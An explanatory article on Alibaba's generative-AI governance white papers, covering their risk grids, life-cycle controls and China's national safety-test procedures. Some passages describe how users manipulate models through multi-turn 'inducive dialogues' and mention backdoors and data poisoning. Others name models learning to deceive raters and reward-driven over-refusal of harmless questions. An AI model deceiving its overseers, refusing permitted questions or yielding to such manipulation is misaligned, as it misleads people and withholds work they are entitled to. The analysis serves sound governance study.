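# Risks named in Alibaba's generative-AI governance white papers

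## The reports, their authors and the terms they use

Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, published a report on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) each year from 2022 to 2024. Governance here covers the laws that apply to AI, a company's own procedures and the technical safeguards in its products. The second and third reports deal with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, and with the large models behind it. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data and usable for many purposes. Chinese writers often call the field AIGC, short for "AI-generated content".

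*全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a 2024 consultation draft on global AI governance by Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba, describes Alibaba as a developer of large models, a supplier of them to other businesses and an important user of them. The company therefore faces the risks of generative AI in each of these roles. Its own models are called Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese and Qwen abroad.

| Short name | Title | Released | Published with |
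|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 white paper | AI governance and sustainable development in practice (人工智能治理与可持续发展实践白皮书) | 2022, probably September | Probably CAICT |
| 2023 white paper | Generative-AI governance and practice (生成式人工智能治理与实践白皮书) | 27 December 2023 | CESI |
| 2024 report | Large-model technology development and governance practice (大模型技术发展及治理实践报告) | December 2024 | CESI |

CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, are both state research bodies.

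### The series, year by year

The 2022 white paper has the least certain publication details of the three. Huanqiu's *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023), a news report on its successor, gives the 2022 paper's title and year, and adds that Alibaba set up a science and technology ethics committee that year. The only account to name a co-publisher is Moomoo's *Alibaba United ICT academy released the first White Paper On AI Governance*, an undated and apparently machine-translated post on the community pages of an investing app. The "ICT academy" in the title is almost certainly CAICT, whose Chinese short name (信通院) translates nearly word for word that way. A timestamp in the file name of the post's illustration corresponds to 13 September 2022, so the paper was probably released on or shortly before that day. The month and the co-publisher still need checking against the title page.

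According to Moomoo, Alibaba wanted the paper to share its practice and thinking on the ethics of science and technology. The post's one example is fraud by sellers on shopping platforms. Sales figures and customer reviews help decide which products appear first in a search, so some sellers forge sales and post batches of near-identical praise. In Moomoo's summary, the white paper calls for an engine that flags suspicious behaviour, adversarial training (practice for a detection model against the tricks that cheats use) and ways of finding groups of risky accounts. The example does not involve generative AI, which the industry turned towards after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of that year.

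The 2023 white paper, which Alibaba and CESI released at a seminar in Beijing, is entirely about generative AI. According to Huanqiu, it surveys recent technical progress, the concerns raised about it and how different countries regulate it. Alibaba said it aimed to analyse the main risks of large models and generated content, then offer recommendations and workable measures from the standpoint of applications. Huanqiu also calls the paper the first work in China to do this systematically, though this is promotional wording from the launch. SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a study of the trustworthiness of large models, is dated the same month and lists Alibaba among its contributors.

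The speakers at the launch mostly favoured development. Pan Enrong of Zhejiang University argued that society should guide AI rather than block it. Zhang Mi of Fudan University warned that competition pushes developers to set safety aside, but she was hopeful about the long term, when models might supervise other models and even align themselves with human values. Xue Hui, a member of Alibaba's ethics committee, described a system that looks for pancreatic cancer in ordinary CT scans. Among more than 20,000 people, it had found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. The company's slogan for the day paired a "firewall" against risk with a "ceiling" that its applications should break through.

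The 2024 report leans further the same way, at least in its title, which puts technology development before governance. Liu (2024), in *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, an article of 30 December for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, counts 2024 as the third consecutive year of such publications but does not give the exact day of release. At the launch, Yuan Yuan, who directs Alibaba Research Institute (AliResearch), the company's in-house policy institute, described the approach as analysing the three drivers of large-model development (computing power, algorithms and data) and setting out a path suited to China. Even her safety example, synthetic (computer-generated) data, was partly about development, as it could help models past their present limits as well as ease some security concerns. Qian Lei, a vice-president of Alibaba, set out the company's safeguards at the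 same event and promised to lower the cost of building applications. Liu, Huanqiu and Moomoo do not give a page count for the report they cover.

No fourth volume has been found for 2025 or 2026. The closest document is an "AI for Good" action report that Alibaba released on 3 November 2025. Huanqiu's *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告 AI向善是技术走向成熟的试炼场* (2025) describes a report on applying AI to social problems, with cases such as low-cost smart glasses for blind people and advice for rural students on choosing a university. The report also raises the question of how to control the risks of AI applications, and "trustworthy and controllable" is one of its six values. But Huanqiu does not present it as part of the governance series or mention CESI.

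A search found no full text for any of the three governance reports, so this description of their contents relies on press accounts and two related documents that are available in full. The first is the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft. *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), the second, is a set of slides that Juan Deng of Alibaba presented in February 2024 at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

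Deng's slides are the best guide to the 2023 white paper, though the link is an inference. Deng spoke two months after the white paper's release and does not mention it. However, the draft summarises the white paper's idea as agile governance by many parties, with a framework that classifies risks over a system's whole life cycle, and Deng's presentation opens with "A Life-Cycle Approach". The draft also lists the same four areas of risk and the same four stages as Deng, but attributes them to the industry in general. It is reasonable to suppose that the white paper uses them too. A topic's absence from the slides is much weaker evidence that the white paper omits it, because a white paper has room for far more than eight slides.

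### Who wrote them

Press accounts credit the reports to Alibaba Group and its co-publisher, and quote people from several parts of Alibaba. Xue Hui, who spoke at the 2023 launch, was a researcher in Alibaba's security department and a member of its ethics committee. Qian Lei from group management and Yuan Yuan from AliResearch took part in the 2024 launch. The ethics committee is internal, and as of November 2025 its chair was Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer. Huanqiu reports that by 31 March 2025 Alibaba's main AI laboratories and several of its consumer businesses had their own ethics arrangements.

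One person, Fu Hongyu, has a documented claim to authorship. He directs the AI Governance Center at AliResearch and is head researcher of the ethics committee, according to the University of Hong Kong profile *Fu Hongyu*. The profile credits him with reports titled *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *Generative AI Development and Governance*. These titles are close to those of the 2022 and 2023 white papers but don't match them, and loose translation would explain the difference. Fu also helped write an expert proposal for a Chinese AI law that might one day bind Alibaba.

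Alibaba Group is the safer credit for the series until someone produces the printed author lists, which would settle who wrote it. The series is commonly attributed to AAIG, Alibaba's AI Governance and Sustainability Lab, which does research on governance and model safety. Members of the lab may well have written chapters, but Huanqiu's and Liu's articles on the launches, HKU's profile of Fu and Deng's slides do not mention the lab.

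### What a white paper is, and what CESI, CAICT and TC260 do

A white paper of this kind surveys a field, identifies problems, describes what the publisher does about them and recommends what others should do. It is not a law or a binding company policy, so Alibaba breaks no rule if it later departs from a recommendation in its own white paper. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba treat such reports as ordinary practice in an industry where technology companies set up ethics committees that regularly publish the company's experience and thinking.

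Such a report is also part of a debate about regulation, and its publisher has a stake in the outcome. The Tsinghua–Alibaba draft openly calls for patience from governments and warns that regulating too far ahead of the technology could lower the industry's expectations. The white papers may reflect the same interest, particularly where they describe a risk as manageable with existing tools.

SenseTime and CAICT describe how they produced their report, and their method is probably typical. They began in September 2023 with preliminary research, then set out a framework, wrote a draft, collected comments and revised it, and the report was published by December. They also interviewed companies that supply large models and companies that use them. Alibaba Group, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group (an Alibaba affiliate) and Baidu (an Alibaba competitor) all contributed. When companies help write one another's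 reports, those reports can be expected to list similar risks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between reports written independently.

CESI, which co-published the 2023 and 2024 reports, is a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It works mainly on technical standards, the agreed specifications that products and services should meet, and it works with both the state and industry. For example, it compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* under the guidance of two national standards groups, with contributions from more than fifty institutions, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of Microsoft and IBM. The paper reviews the AI industry, lists current and planned standards and recommends which to write next.

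The English edition of the *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* describes CAICT as a key research institution that advises the government on science and technology. CAICT wrote the paper before ChatGPT launched and devoted much of it to uses in shopping, film and news.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), part of the Standardization Administration of China, publishes the documents that come closest to actual rules. It administers the national safety standard for generative-AI services and also publishes guidance, such as the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. It released the framework on 9 September 2024 to build consensus on how to prevent AI risks. TC260 did not publish any of Alibaba's three reports.

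CESI and Alibaba also work together on TC260's standards. CESI is listed first among the drafters of the generative-AI standard that TC260 proposed, and the list also includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, several universities and China's national computer emergency response centre. In May 2026 China Daily reported that CESI and Alibaba Group were among the drafters of another TC260 guideline, on AI ethics principles such as transparency and controllability. Alibaba thus helps to write the standards that its own services must meet, and for two years it published its view of the risks jointly with the institute that leads much of the drafting. Although the white papers are not binding, this makes them a useful sign of what Chinese standard-setters and large companies could agree on.

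### How a developer builds a model

Deng traces risks to particular steps in making a model. Making a language model takes four steps.

The first is pre-training, in which the developer collects a huge body of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each prediction, the training program changes them slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Mathematically, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after reading the ones before it. Deng calls this step unsupervised because nobody has to label the text with correct answers. The model can learn anything in the collected text, including private details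 and copyrighted passages.

A pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. To address this, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. The prediction task stays the same, but people have chosen or written the examples to show the behaviour they want.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the main model will learn to produce more of them.

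The last step is deployment, when the public or paying businesses start to use the system. Deng calls this step content generation. The parameters normally stay fixed from then on, but users bring their own text, files and intentions, which the developer did not choose. Image models follow a slightly different sequence: pre-training, training of the part that generates pictures, alignment (adjustment towards what people want) and then use.

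Deng also uses a longer timeline, which runs from model training through service launch and content generation to dissemination. "Model training" here covers all the building steps before deployment. Dissemination lies outside the model, since it concerns what happens to a text or picture after someone shares it.

### Loss of control and frontier capability risk

In the wider debate on AI safety, loss of control (失控) means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The term is easy to confuse with everyday vocabulary in Chinese corporate documents. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its operator's wishes, but this is not loss of control if the operator can still reliably retrain it or switch it off.

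Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba define the term somewhat differently, as the risk that arises when technical defects in the development, design, deployment or use of AI cause it to escape control. They see the greatest danger in connecting models that people do not fully understand to the physical world, as in self-driving cars and robots. They say the consequences could be impossible to trace to a source and catastrophic across whole systems. The focus on defects makes this definition narrower in one respect, because training might lead a system to pursue a goal its developers never intended without any fault that an engineer would recognise.

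At the 2024 launch, Qian Lei spoke of making large models more controllable (可控). He listed careful selection of training data, safety tests before release, protective filters around the model and daily inspections. The stated purpose of these measures was to keep generated content within acceptable limits and the service reliable, so "controllability" here is a different topic from a system that resists correction. Some of the measures might help against such a system, but Liu's account of Qian's remarks does not mention that possibility.

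Frontier capability risk is the risk that the most capable models will enable severe harm, such as by helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It can arise even when operators fully control the system, because a person who wants to cause harm could use its abilities. This risk differs from most fraud and forgery, which are less severe and can be done with much weaker models.

The closest term to frontier capability risk in the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft is misuse (滥用) of frontier AI. The draft's discussion of misuse focuses mainly on military abuse and on terrorists and extremist groups, so it identifies the risk by who uses the technology rather than by what a model can do. In a table compiled from experts' remarks at academic meetings, the draft concedes that agreement on a definition of AI safety will not come soon. It suggests separating risks to human survival from ordinary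 risks, and risks that come from the system itself from risks that the system enables. Under the second distinction, loss of control comes from the system itself, while frontier capability risk is one that the system enables others to cause.

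## How the reports sort risks and attach controls

Deng sorts the risks of generative AI first by the kind of problem, then by the step at which the problem enters a model or its output. The controls are attached to steps in the life of a service, so one control often has to cover several kinds of problem.

Deng's talk probably matches the 2023 white paper, but this is unconfirmed because Huanqiu's report on the launch mentions an analysis of the main risks without listing them. The white paper's list may well be longer. The ITU workshop in Geneva was about security and privacy, and the ITU programme lists Deng, a "Senior Standards Expert", in a session on controls, so Deng had no reason to cover risks such as unemployment or energy use.

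### The four types of risk

Personal information can appear in the training data, what users type and what the model produces. Deng also mentions unauthorised use and transfers across borders, which Chinese law regulates.

Content security (内容安全) concerns only generated output. It covers illegal content (such as pornographic, discriminatory or racist material), false content, and content that violates ethics or morals.

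Model security covers weaknesses of the model itself. Some are common to all software, namely backdoors (hidden ways in), data theft and reverse engineering (an outsider working out how a system functions). Adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model err) and data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data) are more specific to machine learning. Deng adds unfairness and "inexplicability", meaning that nobody can say why a model gave a particular answer.

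The intellectual property category covers infringement in the training data and whether anyone can hold copyright in generated work. The latter is more an unsettled legal question than a harm.

The types overlap. If an attacker poisons the training data and the model then produces racist text, the incident belongs under both model security and content security, and Deng gives no rule for choosing between them.

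### Where each risk enters a language model

Deng's grid for language models sets the four types against the four steps of making and using one.

| | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Content generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Data include personal details without permission | Same | A poor reward model encourages the model to reveal them | A user coaxes them out in conversation |
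| Content security | Data include illegal or harmful material | Same | A poor reward model makes the problem worse | A user leads the model towards such material |
| Model security | Data contain biases | Same | A poor reward model makes the problem worse | A user manipulates the model in conversation |
| Intellectual property | Data include works without permission | Same | A poor reward model makes the problem worse | A user submits someone else's work and gets an unauthorised version back |

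The table groups Deng's sixteen entries by their wording. The entry about users who lead a conversation appears three times with identical wording. The table places it under personal information, content and model security because intellectual property has its own entry for that step.

Bias, for example, can build up over several stages of training and use. If most of the pre-training text refers to nurses as women, the model learns to give "she" a higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Fine-tuning examples with the same pattern reinforce it. If the people who compare answers prefer those that follow the pattern, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Later, a user may lead the conversation until the model states the stereotype outright.

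Deng uses the word "amplify" for the effect of a poor reward model, and the mathematics of the usual method supports this description. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. Under ideal training, the new probability of an answer y to a request x is then proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where p₀ is the fine-tuned model's probability, r is the reward score and β is the strength of the penalty. An error in the scores therefore multiplies the odds of a bad answer. If the fine-tuned model gives a biased answer one time in four, the odds are 1 to 3. A scoring error that multiplies these odds by 6 makes them 2 to 1, so the model gives the biased answer two times in three. An answer that the fine-tuned model almost never gives stays rare unless its score is very high.

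Half of the sixteen entries are about training data, a quarter about reward models and a quarter about users. This makes the grid practical for an engineering company, because whoever selects the data, designs the reward model or runs the service could address the entries related to their work.

### What changes for image models

The image grid has the same four types as the language grid, and its entries for the two main training steps repeat the same concerns about data. The grids first differ at the third step, which Deng calls model alignment, where all four of the image grid's entries are about customisation.

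A customer can further train a general image model on a few pictures, perhaps of one face or in one artist's style, until it reproduces them on request. Deng therefore seems to use "alignment" to include fitting a model to one customer's wishes.

According to Deng, customising a model makes problems with personal information and content more prominent. It also increases intellectual-property problems, for instance when someone tunes a model to a particular artistic style, and makes malicious use more likely. Deng gives no reasons, but one possible reason is that the customer can add back material that the original developer may have removed from the training data, without the developer seeing it.

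At the content-generation step, the language grid covers what users do, while the image grid covers what the picture contains. The picture may include biometric features such as a recognisable face, be illegal or harmful, reproduce an artist's style, or be "adversarial". Deng does not explain the last term, but it normally describes an image built to fool another AI system, such as a filter that checks uploads. Some of these problems can occur even when the user asked for something innocent.

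### Controls at each step, and who has to act

Deng switches to the longer timeline for the controls. It includes service launch and dissemination, which neither grid covers. Deng names the sources of risk and the tasks at each step but doesn't explicitly say who is responsible, so the reader has to infer this from who is in a position to do the work.

During training, the risks come from the data and the model. The developer collects, filters, labels and reviews the data and protects any personal information in it, then tests the model against benchmarks and considers its robustness and fairness. Only the developer can do most of this, because no one else normally sees the training data.

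At service launch, the model gains tools and plug-ins for tasks such as searching the web or operating other software. Deng's controls are a further evaluation of the model, security for the plug-ins, a user agreement, information for users and "model provider evaluation". The last phrase probably means that the company launching a service should vet the company that supplied the model, since it appears alongside the user agreement under the heading "Stakeholders". The launching company, which may not be the developer, is responsible at this step.

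Once the service is in use, risk comes from users as well as the model. The operator reviews content, deals with any that fails, manages user accounts, and controls how it collects, stores, uses and deletes personal information. Users also bear some responsibility under the agreement they accepted.

After dissemination, the operator may have no further contact with the content. Deng's controls at this stage are reporting, monitoring, and tracing the people who publish and spread illegal or harmful material. This work falls mostly to the platforms where people post. China has since added a labelling duty. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC*, providers of online information services must detect AI-generated content and tell the public that it is synthetic. Alibaba Cloud offers a service for doing so.

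Two general requirements, supply-chain management and information storage for algorithmic services, apply at every step. None of the controls refers to intellectual property, although it is one of the four types. The review of training data could cover it.

This division of labour works less well when a developer gives its model away. Liu reports that by the end of 2024 developers had built more than 80,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Tongyi series, according to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that worldwide downloads had passed 100 million. Anyone who downloads and runs a model becomes its operator. Alibaba's content review and account management do not come with the download, so the controls from service launch onwards depend on an operator Alibaba may not know.

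Alibaba's legal terms also place responsibility on deployers for at least some models. Alibaba Cloud's *AIGC模型开源特别条款*, which covers generative models it releases free for learning and non-commercial use, describes efforts to screen training data and make the models safe and lawful. But the company does not guarantee safety or compliance, and accepts no responsibility for the models or their outputs. Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a current web page about Qwen, likewise describes responsibility as "always resting with the people and organizations who deploy it".

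According to the same page, Alibaba enforces its rules for Qwen through automated checks, human review and user reports, with penalties ranging from warnings to suspended access and legal action. Suspension cuts off access to a service that Alibaba hosts, but it has little effect on someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer.

### The two layers of December 2024

By the launch of the 2024 report, Alibaba had grouped much the same controls more simply. In Liu's account, Qian Lei described one layer of safety inside the model and another around it. Futu News' *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI*, another translation of the same article, calls these layers "endogenous security" and an "external fence".

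The inner layer covers everything up to launch. Alibaba selects the training data, labels it for safety, adds safety material to it, and tests the model before release. The fence applies after launch. It protects the model in particular applications, and staff or software check daily whether the results meet the company's requirements for reliability, trustworthiness and usability.

Training and filters fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. Training changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model keeps its effects, but they are slow to revise and a customer's further training can weaken them. A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers. An operator can update it within hours, but it protects only the services where it is installed. Neither layer is dependable for an open model that a stranger has customised.

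Unlike Deng's life cycle, Qian's scheme ends at the running service and leaves out what happens to content once people share it. *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI*, Lin and Zhang's Alibaba Cloud talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also organised protection by step: data preparation, training, fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model). Alibaba staff thus presented the life-cycle approach to engineers as well as to standards officials.

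Qian said that the assessment before launch is meant to ensure the "qualification rate" of generated content for various risks. This rate is probably close to the "sampling qualified rate" in TC260's draft safety requirements for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft defines that rate as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. Alibaba does work with the national standard, since its *Business integrity* page reports that Qwen models were among the first to gain enhanced-level certification under it.

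### Whether the method ranks risks

Deng does not rank the risks. A common way to rank risks is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity, but Deng does not give a figure for either, or even a rough grade such as high or low. Nearly every entry in the grids uses the word "may". The image grid has phrases such as "more likely" and "more prominent", but these compare customised models with ordinary ones.

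A qualification rate measures how often a model fails a given set of tests, but not how severe the failures are. If every failure counts once, a mildly discriminatory joke lowers the rate as much as usable instructions for a bomb. A developer could raise the rate by fixing many small faults and leaving a serious one in place. Separate rates for each risk would be more informative, and Qian's wording suggests that Alibaba calculates them, but someone would still have to decide which risks matter most.

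Other Chinese work includes that decision. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), which came out in the same month as Alibaba's 2024 report, puts a separate assessment step between identifying a risk and responding to it. Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, grade the risks of language models as high, medium or low. They have AI and human experts analyse real incidents together on standardised cards, and they adapt DREAD, a scoring method from software security. The original DREAD rates an attack by the damage it does, how easy it is to repeat and to carry out, how easy the weakness is to discover, and how many users it affects.

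On its current governance page, Alibaba judges severity by the setting in which people use a model. It treats healthcare, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk, and requires a qualified professional to review outputs before anyone finalises a high-stakes medical, legal or financial decision. This review rule is sensible for a hospital, but it applies equally to weak and very strong models, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a new model needs more protection than the last.

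Unlike ranking risks, tracing them to their sources requires no estimates. Nobody had good figures in early 2024 for how likely most of these harms were, and a developer can filter illegal text without them. Tracing works less well when time or money is short, or when a company must decide whether to release a model at all. A company can use Deng's grids to see where to act, but they don't specify any result that should stop a release.

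### Capability and the model's own behaviour

A danger that comes from a model's capability is hard to fit into grids like these, because it can arise without a fault at any step. Suppose a model learns from lawful, properly licensed code and becomes very good at finding weaknesses in software. There is no illegal text to filter or bias to correct, and the reward model may have worked as intended by rewarding good programming. The resulting model could still help an attacker break into a hospital's computers.

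Content security offers a partial answer, because the operator can treat a requested attack program as illegal content and block it. This works when the danger is in a recognisable piece of text, but less well when answers that look harmless individually are dangerous in combination, or when the model acts through tools instead of writing an answer. Deng lists plug-ins as a source of risk at launch, but does not specify whether the control for them, "tool-plugin security", covers what a model might do with a secure plug-in.

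The workshop's theme doesn't fully explain the gap, because risk from capability was on the agenda. In its description of the event, ITU warned that generative AI makes attackers more sophisticated, lets them work at a larger scale and lowers the entry barrier for hackers. The closest entry in Deng's grids is on malicious use of customised image models, and there Deng attributes the danger to customisation.

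The grid's reward column comes closest to covering a model's own behaviour, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to do something its developers never wanted. But Deng mostly presents the reward model as making known problems worse. The exception is that it can encourage a model to reveal personal information, and that harm is already on the list. The grid has no entry for a model that learns a new and unwanted aim, such as deceiving the people who score its answers.

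The grid also handles false content, a more everyday problem, poorly. Deng lists false content under content security, but the corresponding entries in the language grid give illegal and harmful training data, poor reward models and users as the causes. A language model can also invent a court case or a medical study when its data are sound and its user is honest, because the invented text is a plausible continuation. Inexplicability appears in the list of model-security problems, but the model-security row of the grid is about bias and manipulation.

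By 2026, Alibaba was advertising a control on the behaviour of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In announcing a "Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era", it claimed that safety features in its Bailian platform ensure that agents "always remain within defined" limits. This is a strong claim, and it is not a test result. The same announcement introduces reinforcement learning that uses feedback from agents carrying out tasks. A poorly chosen reward would affect what an agent does as well as what it writes.

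## Illegal, harmful and false content

In 2022 Alibaba was looking for fake reviews that sellers had posted on its shopping platforms. With a generative model, the company also has to check the text that its own system writes.

Deng's category of content security includes output that is illegal, false, or contrary to ethics or morals. Whether output is illegal depends on a country's law, and whether it is false depends on the evidence. Whether it is unethical is a matter of judgement, and Deng gives no examples of unethical output.

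Chinese regulators make a similar distinction. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of today's national standard, uses "illegal and unhealthy information" to cover eleven illegal and nine unhealthy types of content. Both lists come from an earlier regulation on online material. Deng's ethical category probably overlaps with the unhealthy types.

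### Political content, and how much weight content gets

Neither Deng's slides nor Huanqiu's and Liu's accounts of the 2023 and 2024 launches name political content. The full text of the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft mentions fake news but does not list political speech as a risk. The white papers themselves may well discuss political content.

In China, the word "illegal" covers a good deal of political speech. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its list of risks starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. CSET published a translation of an earlier version, the same agencies' *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial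 Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. In its summary, CSET describes the main aim as preventing "content the Communist Party finds objectionable", including pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Alibaba reports that Qwen models are certified under the national standard, so the company presumably tests for political content. Deng's slides don't mention political content, perhaps because they were presented at an international workshop in Geneva.

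Content has four of the sixteen entries in each of Deng's two grids, the same as every other type of risk, but it gets a larger share of the controls, including content review while a service is running. Illegal and harmful information is the only source of risk that Deng names for the dissemination stage. The qualification rate, the only quantity Qian Lei mentioned at the 2024 launch, also measures generated content.

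The national standard gives content even more weight, and it prioritizes some kinds by requiring more test questions about them. A provider must test its model with a bank of questions covering 31 risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern discrimination and political or other prohibited content, but only 20 or more on each of the other 14. The minimum is therefore 150 questions for the three openly political risks and 450 for the nine kinds of discrimination, compared with 40 for privacy and personal information together and 20 for infringement of intellectual property.

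### How unwanted content arises

Harmful training text is the easiest cause for a developer to address, but filters never catch all of it. Under the national standard, a provider samples each source before collecting data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy. It samples again after collection, then filters everything that remains. Assessors then sample at least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video and check them by hand, and at least 96% must pass. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the items checked must pass.

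In a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items, 160 could still be faulty. If the sample were typical of a collection of one billion documents, about 40 million faulty documents would remain. A language model can learn to recognize a racist joke from far fewer examples.

Developers therefore also try to teach the model how to respond. According to Liu, Alibaba adds a "security corpus" during training, probably for this purpose. Such material typically pairs a harmful request with a refusal or a safe answer. The standard requires a reviewer to approve every such example, whereas ordinary training examples need only a spot check of each batch. The stricter rule makes sense because a wrong answer in the safety set would train the model to give harmful replies.

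Errors in a reward model can start with the people who compare answers, and training can amplify their preferences. Suppose these raters often see a confident invented answer beside an honest "I don't know", and choose the invented one 70% of the time because it sounds more helpful. The usual training method turns such choices into scores whose difference equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the formula from the previous section, this difference multiplies the odds of the invented answer by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 5.4, so a model that used to invent an answer half the time would then do so about 84% of the time.

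The same thing happens with harmful requests if raters favour a full answer over a refusal. If raters instead mark down every answer that touches on a sensitive subject, the model will learn to refuse harmless questions about religion or history.

The third cause is users, who can lead a model through what Deng calls "inducive dialogues" into producing something it would not have produced if asked directly. A user might request a speech for a racist character in a play, ask for several rewrites, and then ask for the speech without the play. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, and by the last request that text already includes racist material for the model to continue.

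To address this cause, the national standard calls for providers to screen user input with keyword lists and models that classify text. If a user keeps entering illegal or unhealthy material, the provider suspends the service for that user, and it must announce this rule in advance. TC260's 2024 document also called for providers to check user input throughout every conversation and steer the model towards "positive" content. Screening only the latest message would miss the request about the play, because its final sentence may be harmless out of context.

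A model can fabricate information even when its training data is sound and the user isn't trying to manipulate it. References to scientific papers have a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal. This form appears millions of times in pre-training data, but a particular obscure paper may appear once or never. When a user asks for a source on that paper's subject, the model can produce a perfectly formatted reference that combines details from other papers. The pre-training formula rewards probable text and has no separate term for whether a statement is true.

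Engineers call this hallucination. *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), by Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, names it in the foreword as a new type of risk from large models. The 2024 governance report, published later that year, very likely covers it too.

### Remedies for false output

None of Deng's controls is aimed specifically at false statements. Tests before launch and content review could catch some errors, but a reviewer needs to know the right answer to notice a wrong one. False statements are therefore harder to catch than pornography, which a reviewer can recognise on sight. Liu does not explain how Alibaba judges whether an answer is reliable in its daily inspections.

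The Tsinghua–Alibaba draft is more explicit about hallucination, but its remedy is general. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba write that reducing hallucination and combating deepfakes (realistic forged images, sound or video) both depend on better safety technology and engineering. They expect technical progress and the growth of the industry to solve the problems the technology creates. They may be right, but this gives no guidance to a company about to launch a chatbot.

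Retrieval and citation are two well-known remedies for false content. With retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. With citation, the answer names the passages so that a reader can check them. Neither appears as a remedy in Deng's slides, the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft, or Huanqiu's and Liu's articles, though the full white papers may contain them. The plug-ins that Deng mentions could include a search tool, but Deng presents them only as a source of risk. Even with both remedies, a model can misread a passage or cite one that does not support its claim.

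The draft also gives an example of a digital watermark, a hidden signal in an image that shows AI made it. The example is Stable Signature, which Meta released openly. A watermark helps against deliberate deception, such as a forged photograph passed off as news, but it does little about hallucination, because a user who asks a chatbot for legal advice already knows that a machine wrote the answer.

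The national standard requires technical measures to reduce errors and to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This test works for a question like the boiling point of water, but it could count a correct answer as inaccurate where most people are wrong or a new finding has overturned an accepted one. Assessors check that a provider has some technical measures for accuracy, but the provider doesn't have to reach a minimum accuracy score.

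False statements can still lower a model's score in the main content test, because two of the 31 risks cover them. One is the spread of false and harmful information. The other is content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, but it applies to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. An ordinary chatbot that gives the wrong year for a poet's birth would probably pass, because the mistake harms nobody.

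By 2026 Alibaba was describing a more specific remedy for faulty computer code. Li (2026) reports that Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, released a white paper on responsible technology. This white paper looks like a closer successor to the governance series than the "AI for Good" report of November 2025. Zhang Rong, who heads safety at Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, said that the company had built training material from around ten million real software vulnerabilities and used it at every stage of training. He claimed that Qwen now writes the most secure code of any open model on the SecCodeBench benchmark.

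Like a hallucinated fact, insecure code looks right but contains a hidden flaw. Developers can run code and test it for known weaknesses, which gives them many labelled examples of mistakes, but no comparable test exists for statements about history.

### How a test before launch works

Liu's article does not give the number of questions, the required rate or any results for the assessment Alibaba carries out before releasing a model. The national standard contains a full procedure, and Alibaba's test probably resembles it, since Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

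| Test | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | At least 1,000 for people to judge, and at least 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks, by both methods |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 on 17 risks | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 on China's political system, history and culture, and on gender, age, occupation and health | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

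The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The sizes of the banks and samples and the two refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the speed at which Chinese companies compete and replace their models.

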